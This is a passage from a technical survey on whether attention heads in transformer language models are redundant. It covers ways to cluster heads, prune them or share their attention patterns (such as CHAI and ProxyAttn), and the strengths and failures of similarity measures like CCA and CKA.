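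Bali and colleagues read this as a warning that the most important components may be the hardest to replicate. Attention sinks may be a less worrying explanation. In the models that Sok and colleagues examined, the deeper layers contain many heads that attend mainly to the start token, and removing any one of them has little effect. Such heads would be easy to match in every run and would cause little damage when removed, which is enough to produce a negative correlation. Recomputing stability without the start token would show how much of the correlation remains.

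## Grouping heads into clusters and sharing one pattern among them

The 144 heads in BERT's base version form 10,296 pairs, too many to inspect one by one. Researchers summarise the distances between heads by sorting them into clusters, so that heads in the same cluster are close to each other and far from the rest. Clustering could also save computation. If the heads in a cluster are duplicates, a model could keep one, the representative head, and drop the others, or at least compute one attention pattern for all of them. Several teams have tried this, and the results depended a lot on how much of each head they shared.

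### From distances to clusters

Clark and colleagues drew their map of BERT's heads with multidimensional scaling, which places points in a plane so that the distances between them match the measured distances as closely as possible. The match is rarely exact. For instance, no flat map can correctly show four heads that are all equally far from each other, because at most three points in a plane can be equally far apart. The map also doesn't mark where one group ends and the next begins, so a clustering algorithm is needed to assign heads to groups.

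Hierarchical clustering starts with each head in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. In the average-linkage version, the distance between two clusters is the mean distance between a head in one and a head in the other. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) used this method on 20 top-ranked heads in each of 17 models. It defined distance as one minus the Pearson correlation and stopped merging at a distance of 0.5. As the paper notes, two heads in the same cluster can still correlate at less than 0.5. For example, suppose heads 1 and 2 are 0.2 apart, heads 1 and 3 are 0.3 apart, and heads 2 and 3 are 0.6 apart. Heads 1 and 2 merge first. Head 3 then joins them because its mean distance to them is 0.45, although its correlation with head 2 is 0.4.

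The k-means algorithm needs a vector $f_i$ for each head instead of a table of distances. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each head to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its heads, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the clustering error (or leaves it unchanged), where $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of head $i$'s cluster:

$$E = \sum_i \|f_i - \mu_{c(i)}\|^2$$

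Spectral clustering, which Bian and colleagues used, treats the heads as nodes in a network and turns the distance between heads $i$ and $j$ into a link strength $w_{ij}$, which is large for similar heads. It then forms the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W$ is the matrix of link strengths and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums. It takes the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues, uses their $i$-th entries as coordinates for head $i$, and runs k-means on these coordinates. If the network consisted of $k$ unconnected pieces, all heads in a piece would get identical coordinates.

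Spectral clustering can put two dissimilar heads in one cluster if a chain of similar heads connects them. This could well happen in BERT, where heads in neighbouring layers are similar but those in distant layers are not. A single head may then represent the cluster badly.

### How many clusters, and which head represents each

For pruning, Bian and colleagues set the number of clusters to $\lceil 144(1-p) \rceil$, where $p$ is the share of BERT's 144 heads they wanted to remove. Removing 85% of the heads therefore gives 22 clusters, whether or not BERT has 22 distinct kinds of head.

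Another way to choose the number of clusters is an elbow plot, which shows the clustering error against the number of clusters. The error tends to fall as one adds clusters, and reaches zero when every head has its own. One picks the point where the curve flattens, which is partly a matter of judgement.

The silhouette score gives a number instead. For head $i$, let $a_i$ be its mean distance to the other heads in its cluster, and $b_i$ its mean distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster. Then

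$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The score is close to 1 for a head well inside its cluster and negative for one that is closer to another cluster. Its average over all heads measures how good a clustering is and can be used to choose the number of clusters. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) compared two to ten clusters of heads in vision transformers this way, and also used the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of clusters with the distances between them. The clusters depended on the images. In the larger model, ViT-B, the third cluster contained heads from the last three layers on one dataset and heads scattered throughout the network on the other.

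Bian and colleagues also used the silhouette to choose each cluster's representative, keeping the head with the highest score, which may not be the most typical one. Suppose one head has a mean distance of 0.2 to its own cluster and 0.5 to the next, and another has 0.25 and 0.75. The first is closer to the heads it would represent, but the second has a higher silhouette (0.67 against 0.60) because it is further from the next cluster. Choosing the head with the smallest mean distance to its own cluster would avoid this. The commonness score of Bali and colleagues is similar, but it averages over a whole layer instead of a cluster.

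### Clustering on features instead of raw patterns

A head's raw attention pattern depends on the text, so two heads can be compared this way only on the same input. Another way is to compare heads by a few summary features. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020) described each of the 384 heads of BERT-large with 21 numbers. Four are the average attention to each of the two kinds of special token, to commas and to full stops. One is the attention of tokens to themselves, and the other 16 are the attention to tokens at increasing distances. They averaged these features over 1,000 samples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and used k-means to group the heads into four clusters.

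The clusters are easy to interpret. Dense heads spread their attention widely, diagonal heads attend to nearby tokens, and vertical heads attend mostly to special tokens. Dense and vertical heads, the fourth type, mix long-range attention with attention to special tokens.

To check stability, Guan and colleagues fitted the clustering ten times, each time on a random half of the data, and counted how many heads always got the same label. Between 94% and 96% did, in the pretrained model and in three fine-tuned ones. This shows that the sample was large enough, but it doesn't confirm that there are exactly four types, since three or five clusters were also stable. The researchers preferred four because people could make sense of them.

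The distance features count tokens on both sides together, so a head that always attends to the previous token has almost the same features as one that always attends to the next token, even though their raw patterns don't overlap. Heads with similar features can also be far apart in the network. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ran k-means with three clusters on features of heads in ESM-3, a protein model, and one cluster contained 99 heads, spread from the first layer to the last. Feature-based clusters group heads by their style of attention, a much looser relation than having the same pattern.

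Guan and colleagues then tested what each type of head contributes to answering SQuAD questions. They either removed all heads of a type or made them attend evenly to every token, without retraining. The unmodified model had an accuracy of 82.9%.

| Type | Heads | Accuracy with the type removed | Accuracy with even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| Diagonal | 102 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
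| Dense and vertical | 131 | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| Vertical | 51 | 81.4% | 53.2% |

(The head counts follow from the published percentages. These add up to only 99%, apparently because of a misprint in the share of diagonal heads.)

Forcing heads to attend evenly did more damage than removing them, for every type of head. Relative to the damage from removal, the difference is largest for the vertical heads. Removing them lowered performance by 1.4 points, while forcing them to attend evenly lowered it by 29.7. A likely explanation is that these heads are mostly idle and attend to special tokens to keep their output small. Spreading their attention would then make them output an average of the whole text, which disturbs later layers. So another head's pattern could safely replace an idle head's pattern only if it also kept the output small.

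Redundancy may also extend across clusters. Removing the vertical heads lowered performance by 1.4 points when the other types were intact, but by 16.5 points when the dense-and-vertical heads were already gone. The two types may compensate for each other despite their different patterns, although a model that has already lost heads might simply be more fragile.

The results show that the diagonal heads are essential as a group. No experiment removed only some of the heads of a type, so the results don't show whether 50 diagonal heads would work as well as all 102.

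#### Automated pattern discovery

Hand-made features capture only the differences their designers thought of. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a neural network to learn the features instead. They treated attention patterns as 256-by-256-pixel images, hid half of each image, and trained a vision transformer to fill in the missing half. They first had to take logarithms of the weights, because otherwise a few tokens with very large weights dominated and the reconstructions failed.

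The trained network turns any pattern into a vector of 512 numbers. Katzy and colleagues applied it to patterns from three StarCoder2 code-completion models, run on 10 kinds of Java completion task and on random tokens. They reduced the vectors to eight dimensions and clustered them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and needs no preset number of clusters. The method tolerated some changes in position, grouping patterns with diagonal lines in different places, but it separated similar square shapes of different sizes.

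Clustering all the patterns together would have taken too much computation, since even the smallest model produced 79 million of them, so each head's patterns were clustered separately. The clusters therefore show how many kinds of pattern one head produces across inputs, but not which heads resemble each other, because cluster 3 of one head has no relation to cluster 3 of another. One could compare heads by matching their cluster centres, since all the centres come from the same network.

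Most heads in the smallest model had only a few clusters, while many in the 7-billion-parameter model had a wide variety. This variety is a problem for methods that permanently assign each head to one group, because two heads may agree on some inputs and differ on others. On random tokens, few recognisable structures appeared, and the square shapes were absent. For such heads, measuring similarity on random input, as Bian and colleagues did for pruning, could miss patterns that matter on real code.

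### Keeping one head per cluster

Bian and colleagues clustered BERT's heads by the distances between them on random tokens, kept one representative per cluster and deleted the other heads. Then they fine-tuned the smaller model on eight language-understanding tasks, ten times each. On four tasks they could remove 85% of the heads and lose less than 5% of the performance, and on two more they could remove 75%.

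The exceptions were judging grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and rating sentence similarity (STS-B). Bian and colleagues suggested that these results fluctuated because the validation sets were small. That explanation is doubtful, because MRPC and RTE, two of the tasks that tolerated 85% pruning, have even smaller validation sets.

At low pruning ratios, most of the deleted heads were in the first four layers. At higher ratios, the last layers lost many heads too, but some heads in the middle layers were usually kept even when only 5% of heads remained.

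These results don't show that the deleted heads were copies of the ones that stayed. Bian and colleagues ran no control with randomly chosen heads, and left comparisons between pruning methods to later work. This matters because *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, reports that removing parts at random works well as long as few are removed. *Know What You Don't Need* (2020) pruned random heads from BERT before fine-tuning. Average performance was consistently worse than without pruning, and it varied with the choice of heads. So the choice probably matters, but only random pruning at the same ratios could show how much of the 85% result is due to the clusters.

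Retraining is the bigger problem, because fine-tuning changes all the remaining weights and the surviving heads can learn to do what the deleted ones did. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) makes the related point that when the other heads change a lot during fine-tuning, one can no longer match the surviving heads to the original ones, and what is true of the pruned set need not be true of the original. The experiment shows that 22 heads are enough for these tasks after fine-tuning, which could be the case even if all 144 original heads were different.

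For comparison, *Compression of Deep Learning Models for Text* (2020) cites an experiment in which Michel and colleagues removed up to 40% of BERT's heads without a noticeable loss, leaving the other heads unchanged. The gap between 40% and 85% may be largely due to retraining, although the two studies also chose heads in different ways.

A better test would remove heads without retraining and compare three choices of which heads to keep: the representative of each cluster, a random member of each cluster, and random heads regardless of cluster. If the clusters contain duplicates, the first two should do about equally well and both should beat the third.

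### One attention pattern for several heads

In *CHAI*, Agarwal, Acun and colleagues (2024) shared much less and didn't retrain the model. In their method, Clustered Head Attention, each cluster computes a single attention pattern, which every head in the cluster applies to its own values. The method has three steps.

1. Once per model, run 1,024 text samples, cluster the attention scores in each layer, and choose the number of clusters per layer from an elbow plot.
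2. For each new text, run all heads normally on the first five tokens, and use k-means on their attention scores to assign heads to clusters.
3. For the rest of the text, compute queries, keys and attention weights for only one head per cluster.

When head $h$ uses the attention pattern of its cluster's representative $r$, its contribution changes from $A_h X W_{OV}^h$ to $A_r X W_{OV}^h$. Each head keeps its own output-value matrix, so heads in a cluster can still write different vectors.

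CHAI's savings come from queries and keys. A language model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, but CHAI can drop the keys of every head that uses another head's pattern. This reduced the stored data for LLaMA-7B by up to 21.4%. Keys normally make up half of that data, so the maximum reduction corresponds to removing about 43% of the keys. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the model produced its first new token up to 1.73 times as fast.

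Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy on five benchmarks. The largest loss for LLaMA-7B was 3.2 percentage points, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The losses for the larger OPT-66B and LLaMA-33B never exceeded 0.6 points. A version of CHAI with fixed clusters did worse on LLaMA-7B, losing up to 4.3 points, which suggests that heads can share a pattern on one text and differ on another. Agarwal and colleagues also compared CHAI with several alternatives, including random groups of heads, a control that the BERT pruning experiment lacks. CHAI had the best trade-off between accuracy and computation.

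#### Why borrowing a pattern can be cheap

A short calculation shows why similar patterns are enough here. Let $p$ be the head's own row of attention weights, $q$ the borrowed row, and $u_j = x_j W_{OV}^h$ the vector that the head would write if it attended only to token $j$. Borrowing changes the contribution by $\sum_j (q_j - p_j)\,u_j$, and

$$\Big\|\sum_j (q_j - p_j)\,u_j\Big\| \;\le\; TV(p, q)\,\max_{j,k}\|u_j - u_k\|$$

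The total variation distance between two patterns is the share of the weight that moves when one replaces the other. The output changes by at most this share times the largest difference between any two vectors $u$, so a small distance guarantees a small change if these vectors aren't very large.

If a head also uses the other head's output-value matrix, the change includes $A_r X (W_{OV}^r - W_{OV}^h)$. No measure of attention patterns bounds this term, as the example of heads A and B in the first section shows.

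The guarantee is also weaker than it looks for heads with attention sinks. The sink pair from the previous section has the rows (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), so replacing one row with the other moves only a tenth of the attention weight. But if the sink's value vector is near zero, that tenth produces all of the head's useful output, which now comes from the wrong token.

Attention sinks are common among the models in the CHAI paper. In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, several LLaMA-7B heads attend mainly to the first token. In one layer, 28 of the 32 heads form a single cluster with correlations above 0.95. CHAI assigns heads to clusters after only five tokens, when the first token is a large part of what a head can attend to. Many of these clusters may therefore consist of mostly idle heads, which lose little by sharing a pattern.

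The five benchmarks might not reveal whether sharing patterns loses useful information, because they only test the model's ability to choose between given answers. Sok and colleagues found that removing heads with strong sinks hurt performance on maths problems far more than on multiple-choice tests. Testing CHAI on long calculations would show whether its clusters have the same weakness.

#### Sharing the values too

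Agarwal and colleagues also tried sharing the representative head's values. On PIQA, where the model must choose the better of two solutions to an everyday physical problem, LLaMA-7B scored 79.8% normally, 77.8% with shared patterns, and 61.9% with shared patterns and values. Guessing gives 50%, so sharing both removed about 60% of the model's advantage over chance. On the harder ARC-Challenge, the scores were 47.5%, 47.0% and 41.3%, in the same order.

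This result may not show that heads with the same pattern carry different information, because even perfect duplicates could fail the test. By the earlier change-of-basis argument, the coordinates of a head's value vectors are arbitrary. If each head passes the other head's values through its own output weights, as the description suggests, the output can be meaningless even when the two heads have identical output-value matrices.

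*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting a linear map from the vectors of a few reference heads to those of each other head, which corrects for any difference in coordinates. With five reference heads, the maps explained about 76% of the variance in keys on web text. Storing keys and values only for the reference heads halved the memory, but lowered the average score across five benchmarks by 4.5 to 5.5 percentage points in two models and by 9.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Rebuilding keys did substantially less harm than rebuilding values, so mismatched coordinates probably don't fully explain the difference between keys and values in CHAI.

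### Sharing only the choice of tokens

For very long texts, it helps to know which tokens a head can ignore. *ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) shares only this information among heads. It speeds up reading the prompt but does not change how text is generated afterwards.

The method first averages the queries and keys of a group of heads into one proxy head, computes the proxy's attention, and ranks blocks of tokens by the highest attention weight in each block. It then estimates how many blocks each real head needs, based on that head's attention from the last part of the prompt. Each head computes attention over that many blocks from the top of the shared ranking, using its own queries, keys and values.

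In Llama-3.1-8B, one proxy was enough for all 32 heads in a layer. On RULER, a set of synthetic tasks with texts of up to 128,000 tokens, the model averaged 89.5% with full attention and 90.2% when it skipped 69% of the attention computation. Llama-3.1-70B has 64 heads per layer and also used one proxy, but its score fell from 65.0% to 62.2%.

A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters needed about four proxies. Like the Llama models, it uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. It has 28 query heads and four sets of keys, and ProxyAttn keeps heads with the same keys in the same group, so four proxies means one per set of keys. The Qwen result therefore supports sharing a ranking only among heads that already share keys.

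It is less clear why a single proxy works in Llama. The dot product of an averaged query and an averaged key is the average of all products between the group's queries and keys:

$$\bar q_i \cdot \bar k_j = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{a=1}^{G}\sum_{b=1}^{G} q_i^a \cdot k_j^b$$

Llama-3.1-8B has eight sets of keys per layer, so only one in eight of these products is a score that a head actually computes. The others combine one head's query with another head's key. The architecture doesn't require those products to be meaningful, so training must have made the heads compatible to some degree.

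Wang, He and colleagues checked whether the heads agree only because of attention sinks. In texts of 8,000 tokens, they took the 1,024 tokens that one head attends to most and added up another head's attention to them. The overlap was high in all but the first layer and still substantial after they removed the sink tokens and rescaled the rest.

This is a better check than most pattern comparisons have, but overlap is a coarse measure. Suppose one head puts 90% of its weight on one name and 10% on another, and a second head does the reverse. Both names are in both heads' top 1,024, so the overlap is complete, but the total variation distance between the rows is 0.8. Overlap is enough for ProxyAttn because each head computes its own weights afterwards.

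The methods differ most clearly in what each head keeps:

| Method | Shared within a group | Kept by each head | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bian and colleagues | Everything (one head stays) | Nothing | Yes | Under 5% loss on six of eight tasks, with 75% or 85% of heads removed |
| CHAI, values shared | Pattern and values | At most the output weights | No | PIQA falls from 79.8% to 61.9% |
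| CHAI | Pattern | Values and output weights | No | PIQA falls from 79.8% to 77.8% |
| ProxyAttn (Llama-3.1-8B) | Ranking of token blocks | Number of blocks, pattern over them, values and output weights | No | RULER rises from 89.5% to 90.2% |

Without retraining, only the methods that kept each head's own value vectors preserved most of the accuracy. CHAI's success is evidence that heads can share attention patterns, and ProxyAttn's success is evidence that they can share a list of candidate tokens, but neither result shows that one head can replace another.

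Newer work suggests that even the lists of tokens that different heads select overlap only partly. The heads in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* all select nearby tokens and the sink, but groups with different keys select different distant tokens. *A Unified Sparse Attention via Multi-Granularity Compression* (2025) can optionally pool across heads, but accuracy was usually best without pooling. Pooling also made more blocks look important, which reduced the savings. *SPLA* (2026) shares a selection only among query heads with the same keys, by adding up their scores for each block.

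Sharing across layers is harder. *LatentIndex* (2026) tested having three layers reuse an earlier layer's token selection. At 128,000 tokens, this lowered recall for the later layers' attention by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points compared with using their own selections, and the loss grew with text length. When each layer instead made its own selection from a shared compressed index, the average loss was 1.8 points.

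*Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (2026) describes LiSA, a method for sharing whole attention patterns across layers. LiSA's developers found that copying attention weights between neighbouring layers is ineffective unless the heads are aligned first. LiSA learns this alignment with a small network and adds corrections for the remaining differences.

Designers can also build the sharing in from the start. *You Only Index Once* (2026) uses a single-head index to select tokens for all heads in several layers, and those layers also share keys and values. The heads can adapt to the shared selection during training, so the model's performance isn't evidence that heads in an ordinary model would choose the same tokens.

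## Comparing what heads write

CHAI and ProxyAttn worked because each head kept its own values, so a fuller comparison of heads has to include what they write. This is hard because a head's contribution at every token is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the usual methods for comparing such sets of vectors can give opposite results for the same two heads.

### Attention weighted by length

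A head's contribution is $c_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,u_j$, where $u_j = x_j W_{OV}$. The attention pattern gives the weights $A_{ij}$ but not the vectors $u_j$, which differ in length and direction.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the lengths of these vectors in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

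They then multiplied each length by the attention weight, which gives $\|A_{ij}\,u_j\|$, the size of what position $i$ receives from token $j$. By this measure, the special tokens and punctuation marks that dominate BERT's attention patterns contribute little, because heads attend most to these tokens when their vectors are short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that a head attends to a separator when the head's function doesn't apply. BERT also discounts common words through shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and 0.06 with attention weight.

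Weighting by length would remove much of the similarity that attention sinks create. The sink pair from the section on attention patterns has rows (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). If the sink's vector has length 0.1 and the other two have length 5, the weighted rows are (0.09, 0.5, 0) and (0.09, 0, 0.5), and their cosine similarity is 0.03 instead of 0.99. We don't have to decide in advance which tokens are sinks. If we don't rescale the rows, those in which a head writes almost nothing also count for less.

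But lengths don't measure direction. Heads A and B in the first section have the same attention pattern and vectors of the same lengths (2, 2 and 5), so their weighted rows are identical, even though the two heads write in perpendicular directions. Lengths also don't show cancellation. A head that adds (3, 0) from one token and (−3, 0) from another writes nothing in total, even though both weighted lengths are 3.

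### Cosine between contributions

The most direct comparison is the cosine between the two heads' contributions $c_i$ and $c'_i$ at the same position, averaged over positions:

$$\cos(C, C') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i \cdot c'_i}{\|c_i\|\,\|c'_i\|}$$

The cosine similarity between what two heads write ranges from −1, when they write in opposite directions, to 1, when they write in the same direction. A value near 0 is unremarkable, since two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in absolute value, or 0.04 for the 512 dimensions that Vaswani and colleagues used.

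The cosine ignores how much each head writes, so two heads with a cosine of 1 may not be interchangeable, even within a layer. In practice, it also predicts poorly whether one head can replace another, as a later section describes.

The comparison should use the vectors after the output weights are applied. Before that step, a change of basis can alter the cosine between two heads' averaged values almost arbitrarily without affecting what either head contributes.

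Two heads can also have a high cosine because both write the same large vector on every token, even if the smaller parts of their outputs that vary with the text are unrelated. The cosine then mostly reflects this constant vector, which mean ablation would leave in place. Subtracting each head's average output before computing the cosine avoids this.

### Canonical correlation and CKA

Two other families of measures compare how outputs vary from token to token, regardless of the direction each head writes in. Let $\tilde{C}$ and $\tilde{C}'$ be the two heads' contributions with each column's mean subtracted.

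Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works on contributions just as on attention patterns, and the score is again the mean of the squared correlations $\rho_i^2$. Two variants try to reduce the influence of noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the weakest principal components of each matrix, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA takes a weighted mean of the correlations $\rho_i$ instead of a plain one:

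$$PWCCA = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |h_i \cdot \tilde{c}_j|$$

Here $h_i$ is the combination of the first head's columns that yields the correlation $\rho_i$, and $\tilde{c}_j$ is that head's $j$-th column. Combinations that account for more of the first head's output get more weight, so the result depends on which head comes first.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear centered kernel alignment (CKA):

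$$CKA = \frac{\|\tilde{C}^\top \tilde{C}'\|_F^2}{\|\tilde{C}^\top \tilde{C}\|_F\;\|\tilde{C}'^\top \tilde{C}'\|_F}$$

The numerator equals $\sum_{k,l} (\tilde{c}_k \cdot \tilde{c}_l)(\tilde{c}'_k \cdot \tilde{c}'_l)$, where $\tilde{c}_k$ and $\tilde{c}'_k$ are now the first and second heads' centred outputs at token $k$. CKA therefore measures whether tokens with similar outputs in one head also have similar outputs in the other, without directly comparing a vector from one head with a vector from the other.

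CKA is closely related to CCA. Let $u_i$ and $u'_j$ be the principal components of the two outputs, as unit vectors over tokens, and $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda'_j$ their variances. CCA averages the squared products $(u_i \cdot u'_j)^2$ with equal weights, whereas CKA weights them by variance:

$$CKA = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \lambda'_j\,(u_i \cdot u'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j'^2}}$$

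The table lists which changes to one head's output leave each score unchanged.

| Measure | Multiplying by a positive number | Rotating or reflecting | Any invertible linear map | Adding a constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Unchanged | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| CCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| SVCCA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged only if the same components stay | Unchanged |
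| Projection-weighted CCA | Unchanged | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
| CKA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |

A small example illustrates the differences. Let $s = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $t = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ be two uncorrelated signals over four tokens. Each head writes two coordinates per token, so a head that writes $(s, 0)$ puts $s$ into the first coordinate and zero into the second.

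| Pair | First head | Second head | Cosine | CCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different directions | $(s, 0)$ | $(0, s)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite signs | $(s, 0)$ | $(-s, 0)$ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Different emphasis | $(10s, t)$ | $(s, 10t)$ | 0.20 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Shared constant | $(10, s)$ | $(10, t)$ | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

In the first pair, both heads write the same signal in orthogonal directions, so the cosine is 0 and CKA is 1. Later layers have fixed weights that read from particular directions, so if we replaced the first head's output with the second's, the signal would be in the wrong direction for them. CKA is still informative because a model could compute the signal once and write it through two sets of output weights. A CKA of 1 indicates that two heads duplicate a computation, but not that one can replace the other without a change to its output weights.

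CKA and CCA cannot distinguish a copy of a head's output from its negative. The heads with opposite signs also have a CKA of 1, but their outputs cancel in the layer's sum, so replacing the second head with the first would change the total from zero to $2s$.

CCA and CKA give very different results for the third pair. Both heads write both signals, so a linear map can turn either output into the other and CCA is 1. CKA is almost zero because each head writes mostly the signal that the other barely writes. SVCCA is 0 because the stronger signal alone explains 99.01% of each head's variance, so the usual threshold discards the weaker one. With a threshold of 99.5%, SVCCA would be 1.

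CCA also cannot reflect where in the residual stream a head writes. A head's output weights map its $d_h$ coordinates linearly into the residual stream, normally without losing information, so CCA is the same whether it is computed before or after this map. CKA does change, because output weights usually stretch some directions more than others.

### How many tokens a comparison needs

All these measures give high scores by chance when there are few tokens. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every pair of full-rank outputs whose width is at least the number of samples. The CCA scores of 1 for square attention patterns, described earlier, are an example.

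Two unrelated heads can score well above zero when they are compared on too few tokens. Suppose two heads write independent random signals, each spread evenly over $p$ dimensions. On $n$ tokens, the expected CCA is about $p/n$ (as long as $n$ is larger than $p$) and the expected CKA is about $p/(n+p)$. With 64-dimensional heads and 128 tokens, the scores would be about 0.50 for CCA and 0.33 for CKA. With 10,000 tokens, both would be below 0.01. Real outputs at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so a comparison of real heads probably needs more tokens than these estimates suggest.

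For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that scores from most versions of CKA became stable with about 10,000 images. A version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different random initializations. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, but only 1.4% to 15.1% of the time with the CCA variants. But in transformers, every measure had some success, and one form of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. The test only checks whether corresponding layers score higher than others, so it is little help in interpreting a given score.

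### Whole layers and single heads

CKA and related measures became popular for comparing whole layers, but results for layers don't always hold for their parts. Wu and colleagues compared BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and other language models on newspaper text. Different models had fairly similar representations according to CKA. But when the researchers matched each neuron (a single coordinate of the representation) with its most correlated counterpart in another model, the correlations were low. The models seem to encode much of the same information but distribute it differently across neurons.

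Attention showed the reverse, in that different models often had pairs of similar heads although their layers as a whole were less alike. The researchers compared heads by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each head and its best match, and layers by applying CKA to the attention weights of all heads in a layer together. Taking the best match inflates the similarity between heads, so part of this contrast may come from the method. In their comparison of fine-tuned models, many higher layers also had a head whose attention pattern closely resembled that of a head in the first layer. The researchers took this as redundancy that could explain why so many heads can be removed. However, they compared the heads' attention patterns and not their contributions, so the heads could still write quite different things.

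Two layers can have very similar representations without their heads being duplicates. The residual stream after a layer is the stream before it plus whatever the layer adds. If the layer adds little, the two representations are nearly the same, even if its heads write vectors that no earlier head wrote. Studying heads therefore requires comparing what they write, rather than the streams they write to.

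Two heads in a layer also compute their contributions from the same input vectors, so tokens with similar inputs tend to get similar outputs from each head, even if the weights are random. Using CKA, Wu and colleagues found that untrained models of the same family were more similar to each other than to those of another family, so some of the similarity comes from the architecture. A CKA score between two trained heads is therefore hard to interpret without the score for two untrained heads on the same text.

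### When CKA misleads

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that shifting some of the points in a set of representations can destroy its CKA with the original. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the points stays in place and all the others move by the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the shifted set approaches

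$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{\|m\|^2}{v}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the points that stay, $v$ is the mean squared length of all the original points, and the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components. The square root is large when the variance is spread over many dimensions, but Davari and colleagues argue that the whole expression is usually small in practice. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift, the network's behaviour doesn't change.

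A single token can largely determine the CKA between two heads. Suppose two heads write the same signal, +1 or −1, on 100 tokens, but on one more token the first head writes 0 and the second writes 100. Their CKA is 0.01, although their outputs match on the other 100 tokens. If the heads instead write unrelated signals of +1 and −1 on the 100 tokens, and both write 100 on the extra token, their CKA is 0.98.

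Something like the second case occurs in real networks. Davari and colleagues cite 2022 work by Nguyen and colleagues that traced the high CKA between late layers of large image networks to a few dominant images with similar characteristics. In language models, the first token is a likely outlier, because a causal mask leaves every head at that position with only that token to attend to. It therefore makes sense to calculate CKA with and without the first token.

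CKA can also miss changes that matter. Ding and colleagues removed low-variance components from a network's representations, which clearly reduced how well a classifier could read information from the representations but hardly changed the CKA. Similarly, two attention heads could have a CKA close to 1 even if only one of them carries a rare but important signal that accounts for little of its variance.

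Davari and colleagues then trained networks to reach a chosen CKA value, and could make the score high or low without much effect on the networks' behaviour. A high score therefore shows that two heads arrange tokens in a similar geometry. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out, for layers, that this is weaker than one being an identity mapping of the other.

CKA doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which is a problem when clustering heads. Two heads can both be close to a third but further from each other than the sum of their distances to it. A head chosen to represent a cluster may therefore be a poor match for some of its members.

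### Heads in one layer of Qwen3

*HydraHead* applies the cosine to all 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B (28 layers of 16 heads). Similarities within a layer varied widely, and most layers had at least one pair of nearly orthogonal heads. The outputs of whole layers, however, changed smoothly from one layer to the next, so comparing only layer outputs would miss the differences between heads.

The second comparison uses a method called the logit lens to translate each head's contribution into predictions. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the final residual stream by a matrix. Multiplying a single head's contribution by the same matrix gives the tokens that the head promotes. In the middle and late layers, the 16 heads of a layer had many different top tokens, and the KL divergence between their predictions, summed over both directions, was high. *HydraHead* concludes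 from both comparisons that heads within a layer are not redundant copies.

This is good evidence that a layer's heads aren't all copies of one another, but some of them still could be. Sixteen heads form 120 pairs, and one near-orthogonal pair gives no information about the other 119. Unrelated vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, so we should expect at least one such pair. To look for duplicates, one would examine the most similar pairs in each layer and check whether those heads also promote the same tokens.

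It is also unclear which vectors the cosines compare. The paper's equations define a head's output as the average of its values before the output weights are applied. If the cosines use those vectors, they depend partly on arbitrary coordinates. Qwen3 uses grouped-query attention, so some heads share their values but not their output weights. Two such heads with the same attention pattern would have a cosine of 1 before the output weights but could still write in different directions. The logit lens isn't affected, because it needs contributions in the coordinates of the residual stream.

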